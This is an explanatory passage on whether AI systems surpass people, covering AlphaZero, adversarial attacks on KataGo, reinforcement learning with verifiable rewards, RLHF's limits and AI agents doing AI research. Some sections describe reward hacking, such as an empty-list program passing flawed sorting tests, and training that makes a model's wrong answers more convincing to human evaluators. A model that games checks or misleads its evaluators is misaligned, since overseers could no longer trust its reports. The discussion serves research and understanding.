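AlphaZero trained separately for chess, shogi and Go, then played 100 games of each against one of the strongest programs available. Its chess and shogi opponents, Stockfish and Elmo, relied on features designed by people and very fast search. Its Go opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
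|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In tests with one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, producing 44 million in nine hours. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate that many, and a person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years.

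Critics complained that Stockfish had played the chess match at a handicap, with little memory and a fixed one minute per move. Silver et al. (2018) later reported a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament's. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Both matches took place before 2020, when Stockfish itself began using a trained network.

### Starting with and without human games

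DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it also had a better network and a better way of learning, so the result does not show that human games had limited the older program.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, compares the self-taught program with a network of the same design that was trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero, which was trained to win rather than to match people's moves, was beating it within a day.

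Starting from human games does not necessarily handicap a program that goes on to learn from results. AlphaGo Master began with human games and then improved through self-play, using much the same method as AlphaGo Zero. It still lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but this was much closer than the 100 to 0 defeat of an earlier version, AlphaGo Lee.

### What the makers still supplied

AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of each game, which it used to generate legal moves, simulate the resulting positions during its search and score the final position. They also designed the search method, the network and the training procedure. They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the layout of the board and set the amount of randomness according to how many legal moves each game usually offers.

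AlphaZero's designers did not program it with the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a pawn, or that a king needs protection. It found the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. Stockfish, by contrast, had hand-designed terms for pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, along with a book of openings and a table of perfect endgame play.

The method was general, but each trained network was good at only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A person who moves from chess to Go at least keeps the habit of asking what the opponent is threatening.

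AlphaZero therefore passes a harder test than Samuel's program did. Samuel's list included ideas from checkers experts, and the program never played as well as the best of them. AlphaZero beat programs that were already stronger than any human, without learning from anyone's games. Its makers contributed a great deal of knowledge about learning and search, but not about good chess.

### Better judgement or more calculation

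AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have chosen or evaluated positions better. But in the minute it had for each move, it still examined nearly five million positions, far more than any person could, so the match does not show that its judgement was better than a grandmaster's.

Removing the search altogether gives a better test. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, gives the fully trained program an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When the program played without search, simply choosing the move to which its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. This was slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui by five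 games to nil.

The network alone was roughly as strong as a program that could beat a professional, which is hard to explain unless its judgement was very good. Search added the other 2,130 points, enough for the full program to beat the network alone almost every time. In Go, good judgement took AlphaGo Zero to about professional level, and combining it with calculation took it far beyond.

People could have learned little from AlphaZero if its advantage at chess had come only from calculation, since they can't calculate as fast. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in PNAS. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from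 examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these patterns. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, without any explanation in words, and then tried a new set. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new set than on the first.

This suggests that AlphaZero had found ideas that the world's best players lacked but could learn. The evidence is limited because only four players took part, and all of them received the lessons. Some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the result fits the backgammon experts' change of opening, which held up in tournament play.

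### Simple strategies that beat strong Go programs

Tesauro's warning about narrow self-play applies even to programs far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned mainly by self-play, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that normally make KataGo superhuman.

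The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker let KataGo encircle a small group of its own stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save those stones.

The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs, so the fault was not limited to one network.

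Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first was to train it on positions from the known attack, which its developers had already begun to do. The second was to alternate between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third was to replace its network with one of a different design. The defences helped against old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

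This weakness is serious because weaknesses should be easy to fix in Go. The rules never change, the defenders can generate as many games as they like, and self-play already trains a program against an opponent that plays to win. But even in millions of games against itself, a program may never try a strategy that would beat it.

### What "superhuman" means for such a program

KataGo can still be considered superhuman in ordinary play, because professionals who play it that way lose, even though an amateur can beat it. The results form a circle: the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program. No single rating can describe this, because a rating implies that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones.

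The program is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people at the kind of Go they normally play. But it doesn't understand every position as well as people do, since it misjudges positions in which an amateur can see that the ring of stones is in danger. Such weaknesses usually matter little in a game, but they may matter more in a program that controls something important, because an enemy will look for the one kind of situation it handles badly.

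A grandmaster may also fall for an unfamiliar trap. But a grandmaster who lost a game to the ring would probably watch for it in the next, whereas a program whose weights no longer change will keep losing to it.

The attack also supports Wiener's view that a designer who had foreseen all of a machine's habits could easily beat it. Pelrine won because he knew one of KataGo's habits in advance. However, he learned of it from another machine, after people had played strong Go programs for years without discovering the trick. KataGo's makers did not know all the weaknesses of the program they had built, even though it outplayed them.

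### Why games suit this kind of learning

Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and exact, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems lack these. Exact rules let a program calculate exactly what each move will do. AlphaZero's search depends on this, since wrong rules would produce wrong results in every line of play it explored.

Games also make practice easy. Tesauro observed that a program can generate almost unlimited experience without a physical board, whereas a program that learns to trade in a financial market may have only a fixed amount of past data. Bad moves in practice do no harm, so a game-playing program can lose millions of games while it learns.

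The rules of chess determine who won, even if no human understands how the program did it. To learn to treat a disease by the same method, a program would need millions of patients, or a simulation that reproduced the human body as exactly as a computer can reproduce a game of chess. Doctors would also have to agree on how to score a longer life against a less painful one.

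## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Some tasks outside games also have a definite result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Developers use such results to train language models after pretraining, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other usable signals, such as whether a proof is valid or how well a design performs in a simulator. It describes this training as central to models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

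One widely used version, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The procedure compares each reward with the group's average, *r̄*, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the rewards vary: *A* = (*r* − *r̄*)/σ.
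4. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one of the eight succeeded, its *A* would be about 2.6, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every *A* is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often with the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new ability. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time.

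During reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts and is never shown a solution. It is therefore unclear whether this training adds any ability or only brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

### Pass@k

Researchers study this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

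pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

They average this over many problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large *k* roughly measures what it can do at all.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 90% of the problems in 70% of attempts each, and never solves the other 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
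|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 100 | 87% | 90% |
| 256 | 99% | 90% |

The base model solves more problems than the trained one when both get at least 114 attempts at each problem. Training has made the model far more useful, but it can no longer solve a tenth of the problems.

### Evidence that training only brings out existing ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings of this kind in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The trained model's solutions were also quite likely under the base model, which suggests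 that the base model could have produced them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what its trained version can do.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right within 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training encourages correct reasoning, which a count of correct final answers can miss. But guessing can't explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found crossings in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

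In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings are statistically real in nine public models, including four that Yue's team had used. Only one crossing passed his test, narrowly, and it failed once he allowed for the number of models he had tested. He also found that the limit on answer length affects the result, because base models tend to write longer solutions, which a short limit can cut off. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossing with a short limit and a clear one with a long limit.

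With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models did cross, while two larger ones showed no clear loss. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which training had fixed the model on one wrong answer. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

### Evidence that training can add ability

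One of the two small models that crossed came from ProRL, a 2025 project that tested much longer reinforcement learning. Its developers had reported that longer training could extend a model's abilities, especially on puzzles the base model did poorly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as the main evidence for the optimistic side, but notes that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to see what the model has learned.

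They therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for these factories and new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the model's training data. On one family of puzzles, the base model never succeeded within 128 attempts. Ordinary training failed too, because every attempt got the same reward of zero.

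The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Once this had led the model to write a very few programs that passed every test, they switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved the whole family. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that training can never take a model beyond what its base version can do in a realistic number of attempts.

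In a separate set of tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of problems they had practised and some new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports even weaker results in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually couldn't combine them.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether reinforcement learning adds ability seems to depend largely on how hard the training problems are for the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The models first learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 on them but never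 pass@128. When the models were instead trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses don't explain the gains.

The range of difficulty in which reinforcement learning can teach a model something new has been called the model's "edge of competence". Below this range, the model has little new to learn, and far above it, the model has no successful attempts to learn from. This explains why studies of ordinary school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, often find no new ability, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles do find new abilities.

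Reinforcement learning still depends on what the model learned in pretraining. When the researchers set problems in an unfamiliar context, reinforcement learning helped only if that context had made up about 1% of the pretraining data, and failed at 0.1%. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards. The model at first chose between the two methods at random. Through reinforcement learning it learned when to use each, and its accuracy on harder puzzles rose to at least 95%. Models that knew only one method never invented the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

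The pessimists can draw some support from a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), which treats a model as choosing at random among a fixed set of strategies. If every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 must make the model less likely to solve some other problem. For example, suppose one strategy solves nine problems out of ten and another solves only the tenth. A model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes it use the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 82%, but its chance of solving the tenth problem falls from 50% to 10%.

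The proof is sound, but it assumes that training only changes how often the model uses each strategy. The two sides disagree about whether training can also improve a strategy or create one, and the proof doesn't allow for either. Liu also shows that the loss can disappear when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Long tasks also blur the difference between reliability and new ability. A model that gets each step of a 200-step task right 90% of the time will finish without a mistake about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about once in seven. Training seems to help partly by teaching models to recover from mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied models that act, see the result and act again. Trained models outperformed their base versions no matter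 how many attempts both had, although their individual actions were no better on average. When the researchers inserted an error into a programming task, the trained model still succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

### Exceeding the base model and exceeding people

All these studies compare a trained model with its base version, not with people. Suppose a base model could prove an unsolved conjecture once in 10,000 attempts, and training made it succeed nearly every time. Measured by pass@100,000, training would have added almost nothing, yet the trained model could do something that no mathematician can. In 2026, AI systems did prove theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove, which exceeds earlier human work whichever stage of training was responsible. The model that mastered the Manufactoria puzzles went far beyond its base version, but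 it didn't show that it could do anything people can't.

Saying that the base model already had an ability also means less as the number of attempts grows. Yue and his co-authors acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. Ashby's doodling child likewise writes true equations without knowing any trigonometry. Even with 256 attempts, somebody has to identify the right one, so a model that is right once in 256 times is of little use to a person who doesn't know the answer and can't check it.

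The dispute affects how far reinforcement learning can go. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits how far the trained model can exceed people. If it can extend abilities at the edge of the model's competence, each round of training can move that edge and make harder problems usable for practice. Game programs that began with random moves reached superhuman play this way. For language models, there is weaker evidence that training can extend abilities repeatedly. Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over three rounds, but they also gave the models some worked solutions from a teacher, so the models didn't make all the progress by themselves.

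### When people are the judges

Most tasks have no answer key. To train a model to write a good summary or give sound advice, developers often have people rate its answers, or train a second model to predict those ratings. This suggests another argument for a ceiling:

1. Training makes a model produce more of whatever its judges rate highly.
2. Judges can't reliably rate one answer above another if they can't tell that it is better.
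3. So training on human ratings can't reliably favour improvements that people can't recognise.

OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues wrote in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

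Training can also make a model's answers harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which training on approval made people approve of a model's answers more often, though the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing, and evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from under a third to nearly half.

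The argument is sound, but it limits a model to what people can recognise, which is often well above what they can produce. Most people who enjoy a great novel couldn't write one. Someone who can't solve a large sudoku can still check a finished one by looking at each row, column and box. Training on human ratings could therefore produce a model that writes better novels than its raters could, as long as they can tell which of two drafts is better.

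AI can also help the judges. McAleese and his co-authors trained models to criticise computer code, and these models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. They also found hundreds of errors in training examples that human raters had marked as flawless. But the models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with them made fewer false reports than the models alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs. This help raises the limit set by the judges' ability but doesn't remove it, because someone must still decide whether a criticism is right.

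Some answers can be checked without a person judging them. A proof checker can verify a proof, a timed run can measure a program's speed, and an experiment can show whether a new alloy is stronger than an old one. The second premise of the argument still holds for people in such cases, but the checks don't rely on people's judgement.

### The gap between producing and judging

A model might also act as its own judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a cycle in which a model writes many answers, discards those it considers wrong, and then trains on the rest. They measured its potential with the generation-verification gap:

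gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and it keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 24 wrong. About 57% of the kept answers are therefore right, a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. If the model kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach it nothing about which answers are right.

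Measured gaps varied greatly between tasks and models. On school mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a useful gap, but the smallest did not. On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point even for a model that answered 41% correctly, presumably because a model that can't answer a question can't check the answer either. Small sudokus are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Those models gained a lot. One solved about 9% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were right.

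Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a larger gap for facts that a model is still learning. Models learned to recognise an invented fact as true before they could produce it as an answer, but the gap usually closed with more training. After the researchers changed a fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. In Song's trivia test, by contrast, each model judged only answers it had written itself. In both cases, the model could recognise only facts that its training data had contained, so it could not use this kind of gap to go beyond human knowledge.

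If the model in the first example could keep judging equally well, a second round would raise the accuracy of the answers it keeps from 57% to 73%, and further rounds would approach 100%. But Song and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, in both large and small models. The answers a model trains on after each round include the wrong ones it failed to catch. Pass@k for large *k* also fell, probably because the model discarded unusual correct answers. A model that relies only on its own judgement can thus gain some accuracy from what it already knows, but it soon needs an outside check to improve further.

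### Learning to satisfy a flawed check

Outside checks can be wrong too, and training can then teach a model to pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose developers train a model to write programs that sort lists, but their tests check only whether each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list passes every test. If the model writes this program even once in a thousand attempts, training will reward it as much as a correct one. Training may come to favour it, because it is simpler than a correct program and passes however hard the sorting problem is.

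Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that where nobody has measured how far a check differs from the real goal, a rising reward may mean either that the model is improving or that it is exploiting the check. They describe checks in mathematics and code as exact and other checks as approximations. This contrast is too sharp, because checks in mathematics and code have bugs too. In experiments reported in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), realistic bugs in such checks led to high rewards for mostly incorrect answers.

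Researchers disagree about how much damage a checker's errors do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes evidence that training can tolerate random mistakes by the checker up to 20% of the time, and other evidence that training amplifies small faults. Both findings can be true if they involve different kinds of mistakes. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to learn, but a checker that always accepts an empty list rewards the model for returning one on every problem.

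The training record generally can't show that a checker accepts wrong answers, because those answers get a reward of 1, just as right answers do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It also shows that separately auditing some answers can help training reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers, if the audits are weighted heavily enough relative to the faulty reward. But someone must be able to do the audit, which is easy for a sorting program. If no human expert can assess an argument, an audit by people has the same limit as the original ratings.

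### Which abilities have a signal beyond the human level

A training signal can improve an ability beyond the human level if it still distinguishes better performance from worse when no person can do so unaided.

| Ability | What judges the result | Whether the signal continues past the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Playing board games | The rules | Yes, while there are opponents left to beat |
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof checker | Yes |
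| Writing programs to a specification | Tests and running time | Yes, for whatever the tests measure |
| Solving problems from an answer key | Answers that people already have | Only indirectly, if the skill carries over to unsolved problems |
| Forecasting, engineering and laboratory science | Events and experiments | Yes, but results may be slow and expensive |
| Recalling recorded facts | The records | No, except in breadth and accuracy |
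| Giving advice, writing essays and reasoning about ethics | People, or models trained on their judgements | Only as far as the judges can recognise an improvement |

Many jobs combine abilities from several rows. A mathematician can use a proof checker to find out whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Tests can show that a program meets its specification, but the customer may have needed something else. A system could therefore be far better than people at the parts of a job that can be reliably checked and ordinary at the rest.

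Running a company is an example of work with few quick checks. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 questions about executive decisions. The best models gave acceptable answers to about half, while human experts did so for more than 90%. No automatic measure, including AI judges, matched the experts' assessments. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likewise found that a leading model's ratings often differed from the expert consensus, and that rewriting its instructions didn't close the gap. A company's profits eventually provide a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but they may take years to arrive, and it is often unclear which decision caused them.

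Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee progress, because the model must sometimes succeed before training has anything to reinforce. A proof checker could verify a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some solutions are much harder to find than to check. But it would reject every failed attempt alike, and the rejections would bring the model no closer to a proof. Developers can get round this by setting easier problems first or by giving credit for partial results, as Sun's team did with the factory puzzles. For an open problem, though, someone or something must first work out which partial results lead towards the solution.

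## Whether AI systems outdo AI researchers at building AI

AI systems may or may not be better than their designers at designing AI systems. A chess program that beats its programmer at chess still cannot write chess programs, so it has not outdone the programmer at programming. Yang, whose thesis drew the analogy with Einstein's equations, defined a continually self-improving AI as one that can improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. A system could meet this definition and still be worse than people at everything else.

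AI researchers propose ideas, such as a change to a training method, and run experiments to test them. They also choose which questions are worth studying and run whole research programmes, which includes deciding when to abandon an approach. Being good at proposing and testing ideas doesn't guarantee being good at these other tasks.

### Models that search for better training methods

Yang's team built a system that proposes and tests training methods by itself, in a repeated cycle:

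1. A language model writes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas in ordinary English.
2. The same model turns each idea into changes to an existing program.
3. A cluster of processors runs the changed programs and records their scores.
4. The model reads earlier results and writes the next batch. Some of its new ideas combine earlier ones that worked, and others try something different.

The researchers ran this cycle with three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) on two tasks. One was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so that a small model learned more mathematics in a fixed time. The other was to pretrain a small language model to a set level of error as fast as possible.

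| Task | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining (time needed) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | Under 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment. Claude Sonnet beat it by dropping two of GRPO's usual corrections, which improved results here, and then carefully tuning the settings. But its lead was only 0.6 percentage points, and its score was the best of many attempts, so luck may explain the difference.

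The human pretraining record, as of December 2025, came from a public leaderboard on which engineers compete. The AI system cut training time by nearly half, while the engineers cut it by about 94%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI system because the engineers worked directly on reducing the time, whereas the system searched for the lowest error after 25 minutes of training. Yang's team measured the time only for the system's best solution.

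Most of the ideas were poor. For all three models on both tasks, proposals for a new algorithm rather than a change of settings gave results that were on average worse than the starting point. The gains came from running hundreds of experiments and keeping the best, much as Ashby's chess machine would have kept the rare good variation. Unlike a blind search, though, this one made use of earlier results. In a test with GPT-5, ideas that built on those results beat the same number of ideas proposed independently.

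Yang's team also used the scores as rewards to train a model to propose better ideas. This improved the average idea but not the best one, which usually matters most in research.

In Yang's reading, "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity". He also applied this idea to training data. In another experiment, his models learned to write new documents related to existing ones, then trained on the results. A larger model gained 58% of the improvement that twenty times as much original text would have brought, and a smaller one gained 43%. Human text was better, but the models could generate as much text as needed.

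Comparing judgement rather than effort would require limiting both sides to the same number of experiments, which Yang's team did not do. In a separate trial, though, the best of 50 ideas that Claude Sonnet proposed without seeing any results reached 60.4%, well short of the best student.

The human lead in pretraining may not have lasted long. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect in which AI agents beat the human baseline in the same kind of speed contest.

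### Learning rules that machines discovered

People wrote the learning rule that TD-Gammon used to adjust each estimate towards the next one. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a machine search for such a rule. The machine had to find both what a program should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

The rule is itself a neural network. Many programs play games and use the rule to adjust their own weights. A second procedure computes how a small change in the rule's weights would have affected the programs' scores, then adjusts the rule so that programs that learn by it do better. People supply the games, the scores and this second procedure, but they don't specify what is worth predicting.

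TD-Gammon and AlphaZero predicted the final result of a game from the current position. The 2020 rule developed its own alternative to such predictions. Although the rule had developed only on toy problems, programs that used it also learned to play Atari video games to some extent.

The successor, a rule called Disco57, did much better. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the rule, developed on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on them, more than any earlier rule designed by people. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The rule's predictions picked up upcoming events such as a large reward or a change in how uncertain the program would be about its next move.

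The rule had developed on these same Atari games, so its score on them could mean only that it had adapted to them. Better evidence is that it also worked well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of games that were not used in its development. A version that developed on a wider range of environments performed even better.

On this one component, a machine outdid specialists at their own work. David Silver, one of the paper's authors, had led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and inventing learning rules is a central part of his field.

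The search for Disco57's best rule took roughly 34.2 billion steps of play, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up on a smaller budget. At one step a second, that would take a person more than a thousand years. The search also needed people to choose the games and write the procedure that improved the rule. They designed a way of finding the rule instead of designing the rule itself, like Ashby's directors who appoint a personnel manager.

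AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches through programs instead of weights. People supply an automatic way to score programs, a language model proposes changes to the code, and the system keeps and varies the programs that score well. Its developers reported improvements on problems in mathematics and computing.

Google DeepMind researchers later used AlphaEvolve to look for new learning algorithms for games such as poker, where players can't see all the relevant information (*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*). A standard method for these games records regret, meaning how much better each alternative move would have done, and gradually plays the moves with the most regret more often. AlphaEvolve found a version that discounts old regrets differently depending on how much they have been fluctuating. It outperformed the best existing methods, and the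 researchers considered some of its mechanisms unintuitive.

Such results refute the claim that a machine can't improve on its designers' methods. But all of these searches compared candidates using a score that people had chosen.

### From well-defined tasks to research judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether a system that beats researchers on such tasks is also a better researcher, by giving AI agents questions with no automatic score. They found two teams who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and six days. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

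Both papers failed clearly, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help. They first proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished early, with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

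The agents were better at noticing faults than at correcting them. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions rather than redesigning the experiments. A model that can check a sudoku but not solve it has a similar limitation, although no simple rule defines a better experiment as one defines a solved sudoku.

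The study has obvious weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work and may have preferred their own approach. The software around the agent could also have caused some of the failures, although a repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced nearly all the same failures. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's organisers, say they are known for doubting forecasts of runaway progress, which could have influenced how they worked. They also report that their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early decisions.

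Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Of three papers that the system AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a workshop in 2025, one scored above the threshold for acceptance. But peer review at AI conferences is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

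So in the summer of 2026, AI systems' performance on well-defined tasks was not a reliable guide to their research judgement. Two papers can't show that this will remain true, particularly because developers have since released stronger models.

### What the laboratories measured in autumn 2026

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building new ones. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the 81-page technical account of the models doesn't mention this contribution. Company announcements are therefore a poor substitute for systematic measurements. Two sets of measurements came out in November, one about OpenAI and one about Anthropic.

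OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research inputs (such as staff use of agents and its cost), how researchers spend their time, and outputs, including code, experiments and a general index of its models' abilities. According to Udinmwen's summary of the main results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to its research.

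These percentages measure how often agents finish the tasks that people give them, not who thought of the tasks or whether the results were useful. In September OpenAI reported another figure that is even easier to misread, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this counts eight-hour periods of running time rather than discoveries. An agent that spends a whole day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding a better training method.

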